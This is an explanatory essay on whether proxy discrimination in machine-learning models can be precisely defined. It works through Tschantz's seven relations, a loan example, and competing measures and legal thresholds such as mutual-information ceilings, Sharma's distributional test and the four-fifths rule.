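# Can Proxy Discrimination in Machine Learning Be Precisely Defined and Eliminated?

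## What proxy discrimination is, and the argument that it cannot be defined and removed

Proxy discrimination is sorting people by a characteristic such as race or sex using another fact that carries the same information. A bank that never records applicants' race can still sort them by race if it scores them by postcode in a racially segregated city. The worry is older than computers, but machine learning has made it more pressing because a program that searches large datasets for patterns can find proxies that nobody was looking for.

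Nearly everyone who writes about proxy discrimination condemns it. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022), a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute, pointed out that these critics disagree about what it is. He compared the definitions then in use and concluded that research that tries to define proxy discrimination exactly and then eliminate it might be misusing the concept. Understanding his argument requires some machine learning, a little law and one distinction from the study of causes.

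### Training a model, and hiding an attribute from it

A bank that wants to predict which applicants will default starts with its past loans. For each past borrower, it has recorded facts, called features (X), such as income and address, and the outcome (Y), which is whether the borrower defaulted. A learning algorithm searches these records for patterns that link the features to the outcome and produces a model, a rule that takes a new applicant's features and returns a prediction (Ŷ). Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, give the example of a rule that a person with four particular characteristics has a 5% chance of not repaying. The bank then picks a cut-off and lends to applicants whose predicted risk is below it.

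A standard algorithm keeps a feature if it improves the prediction, whether the feature causes default or is only correlated with it, and whether or not the patterns in the records are fair. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, describes a British medical school that had far more applicants than places in the 1980s. The school used a program that reproduced its human selectors' choices from earlier years. To match those choices, the employee who wrote the program gave negative weights to being female and to being non-Caucasian.

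The obvious remedy for that program seems to be removing the two weights. Withholding the protected attribute (A), the characteristic on which a decision should not depend, is called blindness, or "fairness through unawareness". *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a formal definition, which any rule from features to outcomes satisfies as long as A is not among the features. This condition restricts the model's inputs but not its outputs.

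Blindness to a protected attribute fails because other features can encode it. Dwork, Hardt, Pitassi and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, called this problem redundant encoding: a test that is equivalent in practice replaces the explicit test for group membership. The well-known form is redlining, in which lenders discriminate by neighbourhood and thereby by race. They expected the same problem with records of online behaviour, where group membership may be "embedded holographically in the history". Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define redundant encodings as ways of predicting protected attributes from other features. Few people would call a first name a protected attribute, for example, but an algorithm can infer gender from it, as *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) observes, and can then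 exploit any link between gender and the outcome in the training data.

A suspected proxy (P) may be one feature or several taken together, even if each looks innocent alone. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a company which discovers that 90% of the people who drive a certain car model, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. An employer who wanted to discriminate could hide behind that combination, and an algorithm could also end up using it without anyone intending to discriminate. An inspector who checks features one at a time can miss such a proxy.

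### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Blindness helps meet one legal demand, the ban on disparate treatment. Disparate treatment, or direct discrimination, means treating people differently on the basis of a protected attribute. The National Law Review, a legal news site, summarised it in 2026 as a theory about intent in US employment law, in which the employer treats someone less favourably because of the attribute. A model that never receives A avoids at least the plainest form of disparate treatment.

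Under the doctrine of disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, a neutral practice can be unlawful without proof of intent if it disproportionately disadvantages a protected group and lacks sufficient justification. Most complaints about proxies in trained models are of this kind, since the people who build the models seldom intend to treat people differently by race.

The four-fifths rule sets a numerical threshold for disadvantage. The EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, follows guidelines from 1978 that compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. It generally treats a rate below four-fifths of the highest as evidence of adverse impact. This threshold is a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on few cases. An employer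 can still defend a selection procedure by showing that it is valid for the job.

The American terms are changing. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines violate the Constitution, and by October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The employment statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, still has its disparate-impact framework, which private plaintiffs and state agencies can enforce, as the National Law Review noted in July.

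Credit law has moved further. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, changed its credit rule to remove the "effects test" and state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). Lenders are still liable under the Act if they use neutral criteria as proxies with discriminatory intent, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Without the effects test, liability depends more on what "proxy" means.

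### A loan example

Suppose two groups of equal size, group A and group B, apply for loans, and the protected attribute A records which group an applicant belongs to. The north of the city is home to 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and everyone else lives in the south. An applicant's true risk of default is 0.05, plus 0.10 for living in the north, plus 0.05 for belonging to group A.

| | True risk, group A | True risk, group B | Blind model's prediction |
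|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.20 (40% of all applicants) | 0.15 (10%) | 0.19 |
| South | 0.10 (10%) | 0.05 (40%) | 0.06 |

The bank trains a blind model whose only feature is residence. Four in five northern applicants belong to group A, so the average risk there is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.19. In the south only one in five does, so the average risk is 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.06. The bank lends to anyone whose predicted risk is no higher than 0.10, so it approves everyone in the south and nobody in the north. This means it approves 20% of group A and 80% of group B, a ratio of one quarter. That is far below the threshold in the four-fifths rule, though the rule concerns jobs and is only a point of comparison here.

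Predictions for the north and south differ by 0.13, of which residence itself accounts for 0.10. The remaining 0.03 reflects group membership, because a larger share of people in the north belong to group A.

The split depends on a difference between observing that P has some value and setting it to that value. The figure 0.19 describes people whom the bank observes living in the north. Now imagine that the city moved every applicant there, and assume that the risk formula describes causes, so that living in the north really does add 0.10 (worse job prospects, say). The northern population would then be half group A and half group B, and its default rate would be 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175. In the notation of causal modelling:

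Pr(Y = default | P = north) = 0.19

Pr(Y = default | do(P = north)) = 0.175

The same calculations for the south give 0.06 and 0.075. Observing P also gives information about everything associated with it. Setting P breaks those associations, so the difference between north and south falls from 0.13 to 0.10.

Tschantz illustrates the point with parole. Among prisoners whom a model predicts to be safe, the share who avoid reconviction measures the model's accuracy. If the parole board instead set the prediction to "safe" for every prisoner, the result would be the share who avoid reconviction when everyone is released, which does not depend on the model.

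Setting a variable is much easier with a model than with a city, because an auditor can feed the model any inputs and see the result. If the auditor fixes all the inputs, observing and setting give the same result. The loan model has a single input, so its prediction for the north is 0.19 either way. If income were added as a second feature, the two would generally give different results, because observing that someone lives in the north would also provide information about their income.

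### Seven relations

Tschantz broke the definitions he found into seven relations, and each definition uses one or more of them. He calls the protected attribute the target, which is why one relation is named "target unused". The first four rows of the table concern variables. The last three are relations in which one relation brings about another, which he calls second-order relations.

| Relation | What holds | In the loan example |
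|---|---|---|
| Capacity | P can reveal A | Guessing group A for the north and group B for the south is right 80% of the time |
| Proxy use | P helps to determine Ŷ | Changing "south" to "north" raises the prediction from 0.06 to 0.19 |
| Target unused | The model does not use A | The model receives only residence |
| Bottom-line impact | The final decisions correlate with A | The bank approves 20% of group A and 80% of group B |
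| Consequential use | The use of P produces the bottom-line impact | Without residence everyone scores 0.125, the bank refuses all, and the gap closes |
| Capacity-induced use | P's capacity to reveal A produces its use | In part: with both groups spread evenly, north and south would differ by 0.10 instead of 0.13 |
| Substitution | The lack of A leads the model to use P | In part: a model that had A would give residence a weight of 0.10 instead of 0.13 |

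Capacity-induced use and substitution give the same 0.03 here, and in practice they usually occur together. Tschantz gives two invented cases in which only one of them occurs. In the first, P and A both help to predict the outcome, but in unrelated ways, so P reveals nothing about A. Either one would make the model accurate enough, but P is more expensive. The model will therefore use P only if it cannot use A, which is substitution without capacity-induced use. The second case uses ridge regression, which tends to give some weight to every useful feature. The model may use P because of P's link to A and would still use it if A were available, which is capacity-induced use without substitution.

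### Why the relations do not add up to a definition

A strict definition would name a set of relations that every case of proxy discrimination has and nothing else does. Tschantz finds no set that clearly qualifies. He would not, however, call something a proxy if it had no capacity to reveal A, and he generally requires proxy use before he speaks of discrimination. Weerts and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, also hold that capacity alone is not sufficient. They note that an algorithm could probably infer skin colour from the photographs in a face-recognition data set, but that a model can have such features available without using that capacity in its outputs.

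The difficulty is in finding sufficient conditions for proxy discrimination. Suppose a model predicts sickle cell anaemia from a genetic test for the allele involved. The allele is associated with race, so the test has capacity, and the model uses it. Tschantz thinks it odd to call the test a proxy for race, because the test and the disease are much more closely related to each other than either is to race. Requiring bottom-line impact does not help, since the predictions will also differ by race. Requiring consequential use does not help either, because the test causes that difference.

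Capacity-induced use would exclude the genetic test, and the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz build their definition on it. But people object to proxies for different reasons, and those reasons point to different relations. Someone who objects that proxies bring about the outcomes the law was meant to prevent will look at the outcomes and what caused them. If the objection is that nobody should do indirectly what the law forbids them to do directly, what matters is why the proxy was used. Requiring that the model not use A would also exclude a model that uses race and also uses postcode because of its link to race, which Tschantz regards as a reasonably strong case of proxy discrimination.

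He next argues that each relation has several exact versions, none of them canonical. Capacity varies with the measure of association and with the population, and he counts four versions of proxy use. Consequential use depends on how an auditor removes the proxy. In the loan example, if the auditor replaces every applicant's residence with the average, everyone scores 0.125 and the bank lends to nobody. If the auditor instead blanks the entry and the software reads a blank as "south", everyone scores 0.06 and the bank lends to all. Both methods close the gap between the groups, so they give the same result for consequential use here, but they might not if the model had more features. The auditor must also choose whether to retrain the model after the removal, which tests the learning algorithm's use of the proxy, or to leave it as it is, which tests the finished model's use.

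Tschantz's remaining premise is that most of the relations hold weakly for most features. Many variables correlate at least slightly with race, and he quotes the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's remark that "there are so many proxies to race". Use is nearly as common, since some algorithms give a little weight to any feature slightly associated with the outcome. A definition that counts every degree of capacity and use will therefore cover a great many features of ordinary models. Avoiding this requires a cut-off, and Tschantz finds no firm one. He instead offers a sliding scale, on which the charge of proxy discrimination becomes more justified as more of the relations hold, as they hold more strongly, and as the attributes at stake become more important and sensitive.

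Auditors could disagree even about the loan model, where all seven relations hold at least in part. One who looks for capacity, use and bottom-line impact will find flagrant proxy discrimination. Another, who cares about capacity-induced use, might subtract the 0.03 that comes from residence's link with group membership and use the causal figures, 0.175 for the north and 0.075 for the south. At a cut-off of 0.10, the bank would still approve every applicant from the south and refuse every applicant from the north, so this auditor could report that the proxy part of the model changed no decisions.

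### Narrowness, overbreadth and the cluster of concerns

Tschantz's conclusion contains three claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

Overbreadth is the claim that a definition faithful to ordinary usage would disallow almost all classification. Whether this is true is largely an empirical question. It depends on how many everyday features reveal protected attributes, how strongly they do so, and how much accuracy a model loses when that information is removed. The claim would be wrong if only a few features revealed much about protected attributes, or if removing that information reduced accuracy only slightly.

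Narrowness is the claim that any definition strict enough to spare ordinary models will be artificial, and that its subject "would be better called something else". This is harder to test, because "artificial" is a judgement. A fair standard might be whether there is a reason for where a definition draws the line, and whether it covers the cases people object to while excluding the genetic test. Having a cut-off should not in itself count against a definition. Regulators have used the four-fifths rule for decades, though it draws a line across a continuous ratio and allows exceptions on both sides. Tschantz himself sees some use in detecting or suppressing well-chosen subsets of the most worrying cases, so part of his disagreement with researchers who do this is about what to call it.

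The third claim is that "proxy discrimination" remains a useful name for a cluster of related concerns, even though it cannot by itself separate permitted features or models from forbidden ones. Tschantz suggests that the concept may be "essentially contested", a philosopher's term for a concept whose proper use reasonable people continue to dispute. He does not consider this a defect, because he thinks the phrase arose largely as a lament about how unavoidable unequal impacts are under machine learning. This claim does not follow from the other two and has to be judged separately. A name can cover a loose group of concerns even if some of them have exact definitions. Tschantz also reached his view by surveying the definitions available in 2022, and even if all of those fail, that would not show that no definition could succeed.

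## How the choice of measure decides what counts as a proxy

Capacity involves only the suspected proxy P and the protected attribute A, and statisticians have long measured the association between two variables, so it looks like the easiest of the seven relations to define. But Tschantz found so many reasonable measures that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and accuse many features that are not very associated with A in general. How much this matters depends on how much the measures disagree.

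### Three measures and a rare marker

The most familiar measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two variables follow a straight line. When A and P are both yes-or-no variables, it is

corr(A, P) = [Pr(A and P) − Pr(A) Pr(P)] / √[Pr(A)(1 − Pr(A)) Pr(P)(1 − Pr(P))]

Here Pr(A) is the share of people who belong to the group and Pr(P) is the share who have the feature.

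Mutual information is the average amount by which learning P reduces uncertainty about A, in bits:

I(A; P) = Σ Pr(a, p) log₂ [Pr(a, p) / (Pr(a) Pr(p))]

The sum runs over every combination of values. Mutual information detects a relation of any shape between A and P, and it is zero only if they are independent. With two groups of equal size, it reaches its maximum of one bit when P determines A.

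The highest local rate is the largest share of group members found among people with any one value, or range of values, of P:

max over R of Pr(A = 1 | P in R)

A region R is a set of values of P. Correlation and mutual information average over the whole population, while the highest local rate depends only on the most revealing region.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of a population, and 5% of its members, and nobody else, have some marker in their records. Among 10,000 people, 1,000 belong to the group and 50 of those have the marker. The correlation between group membership and the marker is (0.005 − 0.0005) / (0.3 × 0.0705), or about 0.21.

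Mutual information measures how much knowing about the marker reduces uncertainty about group membership, on average. Without the marker, that uncertainty is 0.469 bits. The marker removes all of it for the 50 people who have it but barely changes it for the other 9,950, among whom the share of members falls only from 10% to 9.5%. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.452 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.017 bits. Yet the highest local rate is 100%, because everyone who has the marker is a member.

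| | Residence in the loan example | Rare marker |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with A | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Mutual information with A | 0.278 bits | 0.017 bits |
| Highest local rate | 80% | 100% |

Residence is the stronger proxy on the first two measures and the weaker one on the third. A lender would do better with residence to sort everyone by group, but with the marker to pick out a few members without mistakes.

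Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, produced the same disagreement in simulated data. Sharma works at Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace. The simulation had three features and 10,000 records, 20% of them for members of the group. The share of members rose steadily with the value of the first feature. For the second, members were concentrated in a narrow band near the middle. The third was a yes-or-no feature that was "yes" for only 1% of records. Sharma built all three so that about 83% of the people in the most revealing region were members. But their correlations with membership were 0.57, 0.02 and 0.16, and their mutual information with it, converted to bits, was about 0.29, 0.14 and 0.013.

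In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts and colleagues report a mutual-information score of 0.271 for sex and "relationship to the householder" in US census records, on a scale where 1 would mean that the two variables were interchangeable. But nearly everyone recorded as a husband was male, and nearly everyone recorded as a wife was female. The score was low because the variable's other categories, such as "unmarried", reveal less about sex. The researchers recommend looking at the full table of how often each pair of values occurs together.

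Even the highest local rate can miss a link that runs in the other direction. Weerts and colleagues consider a country where same-sex couples cannot marry, so nearly all gay people have the status "never married". Suppose that 5% of adults are gay and that 40% of straight adults have also never married. Only about 12% of never-married adults are then gay, but a bank that rejected all never-married applicants would reject nearly every gay applicant. Some definitions therefore require A and P each to predict the other.

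### Who is in the data, and what else the model receives

The figures also depend on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that is uncorrelated with the protected attribute in the world as a whole, strongly correlated in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. A company builds a hiring model that uses this feature and markets it worldwide, but only Americans use the model, especially in Georgia, and within Georgia especially in Atlanta. Whether the feature has capacity depends on which of these places the auditor examines.

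This can happen easily. In the city from the loan example, 80% of northerners belong to group A. Suppose the bank also lends in a second city of the same size, where the figure is only 20%. Across both cities, half of all northerners belong to each group, so living in the north does not help predict group membership and the mutual information is zero. Within either city it is still 0.278 bits. Auditors could check every subpopulation separately, but Tschantz doubts that they could do this without a huge increase in the number of proxies. If they instead define proxies relative to particular populations, they have to decide which populations matter. Weerts and colleagues point out that an insurer's customers are not a random sample of the public, because marketing and the policies on offer affect who applies. A feature could be a proxy among those customers but not in the country as a whole,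 or the reverse.

The two cities also show why a model's other features matter. A model that receives only "north" or "south" cannot tell the groups apart in the pooled data, but one that also receives the name of the city can. Tschantz shows the same effect using "exclusive or" (XOR), an operation that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Let A be 0 or 1, let a fair coin toss set X₁ to 0 or 1, and let P = A XOR X₁. Half of each group has P = 1, so P on its own carries no information about A. A model that also receives X₁ can calculate P XOR X₁, which equals A for every person.

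His more realistic example is the language someone speaks at home, which is much more strongly associated with being an immigrant once we know which country the home is in. Depending on the definition, language could be a proxy for immigrant status on its own, it could be a proxy only given the country, or the two could be a proxy together. Weerts and colleagues give a similar example of someone who attended a school that used to admit only boys and is above a certain age. Neither fact necessarily reveals the person's sex, but together they may make it certain that the person is a man.

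An auditor might try to address this by measuring the association between P and A among people who are alike in every other feature. With many features, this splits people into so many small groups that some will show an association by chance. A regression that pools the groups avoids that problem, but then the result depends on which regression the auditor chose.

### The model, the sample and people's beliefs

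Capacity can also depend on the type of model. Suppose that the protected attribute A is the product of two numerical features, X₁ × X₂. A linear model cannot compute this product because it only adds up weighted features, but a more flexible model can. However, a more flexible model is not always more likely to use a given feature as a proxy. Tschantz adds a third feature, X₃, which equals the product plus some random noise. A linear model may use X₃ as a rough substitute for A, while a model that can multiply doesn't need X₃ because it can compute A exactly from X₁ and X₂.

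The same problem affects a measure that considers all the features together. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a test in which the auditor trains a classifier to predict A from all the non-protected variables and takes high accuracy as a sign that those variables can substitute for A. A good enough classifier would solve the XOR case, but the result then depends on the classifier, and rare markers barely change accuracy. In the case above, guessing that nobody belongs to the group is right 90% of the time, and using the marker raises this to 90.5%.

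Auditors rarely have data on the whole population, and a biased sample can create an association or hide one. The sample used to train a model may also differ from the one used to audit it, so developers and auditors can disagree about whether a proxy is real. In the census data that Weerts and colleagues examined, all 23 people born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but the researchers doubted that 23 people out of 48,842 were enough for the association to be statistically significant.

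Finally, people can act on associations that do not exist. An employer who wrongly believes that some hobby is common in a group may reject people who have it. Tschantz suggests that a definition covering such cases has to calculate capacity from the employer's beliefs instead of from the population. The awkward result is that a false belief can make the hobby a proxy.

Some of these choices have sensible answers. The population should presumably be the one on which the model makes decisions, and the other features should be those the model receives. That would settle the Atlanta case for any particular employer and the XOR case for any particular model. But a feature would then count as a proxy only relative to a particular model and population, so an auditor would have to check again whenever either changed.

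### Why a strong association is not enough

Requiring a stronger association with race would exclude the many features that are only faintly related to it. But Tschantz's genetic test for sickle cell anaemia could meet any such requirement without being a stand-in for race.

Suppose the rare marker is an allele that causes a disease, and a hospital uses it to predict who will fall ill. Now suppose the marker is membership of an ethnic club, and a bank uses it to refuse loans. The correlation, the mutual information and the highest local rate are the same in both cases, because none of them depends on the outcome Y. No cut-off on any of the three could therefore distinguish the hospital's use of the marker from the bank's.

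One possible repair is to take the outcome into account. Under a definition by Kraemer and colleagues, which Tschantz cites, P counts as a proxy only if A is more strongly associated with Y than P is. This would exclude the genetic test, which is much more closely related to the disease than race is. But it would also exclude residence in the loan example. The default rate differs by 13 percentage points between the north (19%) and the south (6%), but by 11 between group A (18%) and group B (7%), so residence is more strongly associated with default than group membership is. Yet part of residence's predictive power comes from group membership. A better repair would have to separate that part from the rest, which requires asking why the feature predicts the outcome.

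### A ceiling on mutual information

Lenders need a rule for deciding which features to review. In *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues used 35 interviews to describe how US financial institutions test for discrimination. According to Sharma, they found that institutions often keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables" and that regulators have given them no concrete guidance on measures. Two proposals from 2026 would give lenders a number to use.

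The first proposal comes from Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, an essay published by the Stanford Law Review. The law would presume discrimination if the mutual information between a model's output and a protected attribute exceeded a set ceiling, for example 0.1 bits, though the deploying organisation could still try to justify the model. In Swisher's example, a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. Its output carries 0.278 bits of information about race, well over the ceiling. The loan model approves 80% of one group and 20% of the other, so it would exceed the ceiling by the same amount.

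An advantage of this test is that nobody has to identify the feature responsible. If a disparity comes from the interaction of a hundred features, plaintiffs may be unable to point to any one of them. But a test of outputs does not measure whether a feature can reveal A. It measures bottom-line impact, and for that the four-fifths rule already exists. The two tests can give different verdicts:

| Approval rates in two groups of equal size | Ratio of the rates | Mutual information | Four-fifths rule | Ceiling of 0.1 bits |
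|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.25 | 0.278 bits | Fails | Fails |
| 60% and 40% | 0.67 | 0.029 bits | Fails | Passes |
| 18% and 0% | 0 | 0.096 bits | Fails | Passes |
| 100% and 80% | 0.80 | 0.108 bits | Passes | Fails |

A model that approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other is well below the ceiling. If the two rates move apart evenly, the model fails only when they reach about 68% and 32%. The third row is more troubling, because a hiring model that recommended 18% of white applicants and no Black applicants would pass. Most applicants of both races would be rejected, so a rejection would reveal little about an applicant's race.

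Lowering the ceiling would catch the second and third rows, but it could not make the two tests agree. Approval rates of 50% and 40% have the same ratio as rates of 100% and 80% but carry only 0.007 bits, about a fifteenth as much.

The group's size also matters. The uncertainty about membership of a group that makes up 1% of the population is only 0.081 bits, so even an output that matched membership exactly would fall below a ceiling of 0.1 bits. Swisher suggests in a footnote dividing the mutual information by the uncertainty about A and setting the ceiling at, for example, 10%. This solves that problem, but the two ceilings can give different results. Suppose a bank refuses everyone in a group that makes up 10% of applicants and approves half of everyone else. Its decisions carry 0.093 bits about membership, which is below the 0.1-bit ceiling, but this is 20% of the uncertainty about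 membership, twice the 10% ceiling.

### A separate threshold for each group

Sharma's distributional proxy test evaluates features one at a time by their highest local rate. It finds the region of P where group members are most concentrated and checks whether their share there reaches a threshold, T.

The obvious choice would be a single threshold for all groups, such as 95%. Sharma's objection is that this requires much stronger evidence for small groups than for large ones. The strength of the evidence is the Bayes factor, B, which is how many times likelier a member is than a non-member to fall in the region:

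B = Pr(P in R | A = 1) / Pr(P in R | A = 0)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone in the region belongs to the group are B times the odds in the population at large. If half the population belongs to the group, a region reaches 95% when B is 19. If the group makes up 3% of the population, B has to be about 614, and if it makes up 80%, only 4.75. Sharma therefore fixes B and works out the threshold from π, the group's share of the population:

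T(B, π) = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B set at 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up 50% of the population, 68% for one that makes up 10%, and 37% for one that makes up 3%. The rare marker counts as a proxy because its local rate of 100% is well above its threshold of 68%.

Treating the evidence equally has a drawback. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, the threshold falls to 16%, so a feature can count as a proxy even if five out of six people who have it do not belong to the group. Such a feature is strong statistical evidence of membership, because it multiplies the odds by 19, but it does not reliably identify members. Choosing a measure therefore also means deciding whether capacity refers to the strength of the evidence or the certainty of the conclusion.

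Residence in the loan example does not count as a proxy at the 95% threshold. A member of group A is four times as likely as a member of group B to live in the north, which corresponds to only 80%. This is a serious problem for a test of proxies, because a neighbourhood that stands in for race is the standard example of one. Residence would count if B were set at 3, which lowers the threshold to 75%.

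Sharma sets B at 19 for illustration in the simulations, and at 3 in a later experiment on Californian census data. Sharma describes 3 as the conventional level for evidence worth reporting. At that level, having no high-school diploma counts as a proxy for the census category "some other race alone", because the lower estimate of that group's share among people without a diploma is 29%, just over the threshold of 28%. With B at 19, the threshold would be about 72%, and the feature would fall well short of counting as a proxy.

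The size of the regions matters as much. The highest rate is just the group's share of the population if one region contains everybody, and it is always 100% if each person has their own region. Sharma mostly divides numerical features into ten regions of equal size. Suppose the rare marker were a narrow band of some numerical feature, and all 50 people in the band fell into one of ten regions, alongside 950 others. Only about 14% of the people in that region would be group members, far below the 68% threshold. Two hundred regions of 50 people each could isolate the band and give a rate of 100%. But very small regions produce false alarms. If 10,000 people were divided into regions of three, about three regions would consist entirely of group members by chance. Sharma recommends using a cautious lower estimate of each region's rate, which reduces false alarms but makes small pockets harder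 to find.

Lenders usually do not know applicants' race and have to estimate it, often from surnames and addresses. Errors in these estimates pull every region's rate towards the average. In Sharma's example, a region where 95% of people are members of the protected group appears to have only 86%. Sharma shows how to lower the threshold to compensate if the errors are unrelated to the feature being tested. This correction fails for postcodes, the best-known proxy, if the lender used addresses to estimate race, because the errors are then related to postcode.

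The test checks features one at a time, so it would also pass P in the XOR case. Sharma acknowledges that several features can each stay below the threshold and still together reveal the group, and relies on checks for disparate impact to catch such combinations.

### Comparing models instead of setting a limit

Fagan, in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* (2025), tries to replace an absolute standard with a comparison between models. Fagan defines proxy power as how much a protected attribute indirectly explains the outcome through a model's features, and argues that if two models predict equally well, the law should prefer the one with less of it. Suppose a bank can use either a credit-score model or a model based on customers' online behaviour, and both predict repayment correctly 95% of the time. If race indirectly explains 8% of the variation in repayment through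 the first model's features and 5% through the second's, the bank should use the second.

This would avoid the question of how much capacity is too much, at least where a rival model exists. But it still needs a measure, and the one Fagan describes in most detail has a serious flaw. The analyst calculates R-squared, the share of the variation in repayment that the model's features explain, then adds race and calculates it again. If R-squared rises from 65% to 70%, the model's proxy power is 5%.

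But the rise in R-squared measures what race adds to the features, and race adds nothing when a feature already contains all the information about it. In the loan example, the measure falls as residence becomes a better proxy. Adding group membership to residence raises R-squared by about 0.37 percentage points. The rise would be 0.57 points in a perfectly integrated city, where residence reveals nothing about group membership, and zero in a completely segregated one.

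Fagan's opening example has the same problem. In it, a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts together explain all the variation in loan defaults, but only because they reveal marital status. Adding marital status cannot raise R-squared above 100%, so these two perfect proxies would have a proxy power of zero. Fagan warns that the measure can be inaccurate and that its usefulness depends on context. He also mentions multiplying a feature's correlation with the protected attribute by the feature's importance in the model. That product would at least rise as residence became a better proxy, though he cautions that it may also be inaccurate.

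Small differences in proxy power are hard to measure reliably, so Fagan also reintroduces a limit, suggesting that lawmakers might learn from experience to set a cap, perhaps 5%, and ignore differences between models that fall below it.

### What a convention can settle

Swisher concedes that any ceiling would be somewhat arbitrary but points out that the four-fifths rule is too. This is a good answer to Tschantz's complaint that there is no firm cut-off, because when everyone agrees on the scale, moving the cut-off only adds or removes borderline cases.

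It is a weaker answer to Tschantz's complaint that there is no canonical measure. Residence ranks above the rare marker on mutual information and below it on the highest local rate, so no cut-off can make the two measures agree. The choice between them has to depend on what one is worried about. Someone worried that a model could single out individual members of a group has good reason to use the highest local rate. If the worry is that decisions divide whole groups, the model's outputs are the right thing to examine, and comparing approval rates may work better than mutual information. A measure chosen this way is narrower than "proxy discrimination", but there is a reason for what it covers, so it is not artificial in the sense that his argument requires.

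Agreeing on a measure and a cut-off would not resolve the sickle-cell case. An auditor can use a measure of capacity to choose which features to examine, but the measure alone cannot show that a model is using one of them as a stand-in for race.

It also matters who sets the convention. The four-fifths rule came from public agencies, and employers cannot change it. Sharma leaves B and the size of the regions to the organisation that runs the test. Upstart funded the research and has patent applications pending on some of the technology and methods in the paper, which also proposes a way of adjusting features that fail the test. To help set B, Sharma suggests looking at features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, which differ clearly between demographic groups. A lender who sets B high enough for credit scores to pass has decided in advance that the test will not flag them.

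## How many ordinary features reveal protected attributes

Tschantz's charge of overbreadth depends on the factual premise that almost every useful feature is a proxy to some degree. This could mean that almost any single feature has a detectable association with a protected attribute such as race or sex, that almost any single feature has a strong association with one, or that a model's features reveal race or sex when combined, even if each is only weakly associated with them. The evidence for these three claims differs a great deal, and so do their consequences for defining proxy discrimination.

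### What a large sample can detect

An association is statistically significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. For a small correlation r in a sample of n people, this requires roughly

|r| × √n > 1.96

A correlation of 0.01 is statistically significant with about 38,400 people, since (1.96 / 0.01)² = 38,416. With ten million records, a lender could detect a correlation of 0.0006.

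To see how small 0.01 is, suppose that 50.5% of group A and 49.5% of an equally large group B own a dog. Someone who guessed "group A" for dog owners and "group B" for everyone else would be right 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 80% for residence in the loan example. Statistical significance shows that an association probably exists, but its practical significance depends on its size, which does not grow with the sample.

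The census data that Weerts and colleagues examined, which Sharma also used, show that a correlation can be statistically significant without being informative. The data cover 48,842 people, so a correlation of about 0.009 is significant. The correlation between having a bachelor's degree as one's highest qualification and being American Indian is more than three times that size. But American Indians make up 1% of everyone in the data and 0.4% of people with that qualification, so knowing that someone has it gives almost no information about whether they are American Indian.

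Some researchers with large datasets don't report statistical significance. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) left out significance tests in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, a study of whether models can recognise race in X-rays and other scans. Their datasets and effects were so large that every test would have been significant, so they considered the tests uninformative.

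Most facts about people have at least a slight connection with race, sex or age, because income, region and family history affect so many of them. With enough records, a statistician could probably show that almost any feature is associated with at least one protected attribute. A definition of a proxy based on such a test would be flawed, because a lender's features would become proxies as it gained customers, even if the mix of customers stayed the same.

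### Few single features are strong proxies

Strong associations are much less common. The census data have twelve features besides sex and race, and Sharma tested them against seven groups: men, women and five racial categories. When B, the required strength of evidence, was set at 19, the test flagged 16 values, all from only three of the twelve features: relationship to the householder, occupation and country of origin.

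Two of those values are "husband" and "wife", which cover 45% of the people in the data. A third is work in private household service, where 94% of workers were women. The other 13 are countries such as Jamaica, China and Ecuador, which together account for less than 3% of people. Only 20% of people from the Dominican Republic were in the racial category "other", but that was enough to meet Sharma's threshold, which is lower for small groups.

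More features count as proxies when B is lower. With B at 3, marital status would also count as a proxy for sex, because being married multiplies the odds of being male by 3.8 in these data. Sharma doesn't report the total number of features flagged in the Californian census data, where B was 3.

Purchases can also reveal protected attributes. In *Coming apart?*, Bertrand and Kamenica (2020) used an annual survey of 15,000 to 22,000 Americans about more than 7,000 products, services and brands. They measured how well the answers predicted a person's group, using equal numbers from each group so that a blind guess would be right half the time. They did the same with a smaller survey of social attitudes. The table gives their results for 2016.

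| Data | Group to guess | Best single item | All items together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases and possessions | White or non-white | 64% (owning a battery flashlight) | About 87% |
| Purchases and possessions | Male or female | 88% (using women's hair products) | Nearly 100% |
| Social attitudes | White or non-white | 67% (whether police may ever strike a citizen) | 75% |
| Social attitudes | Male or female | 61% (having seen an X-rated film that year) | 69% |

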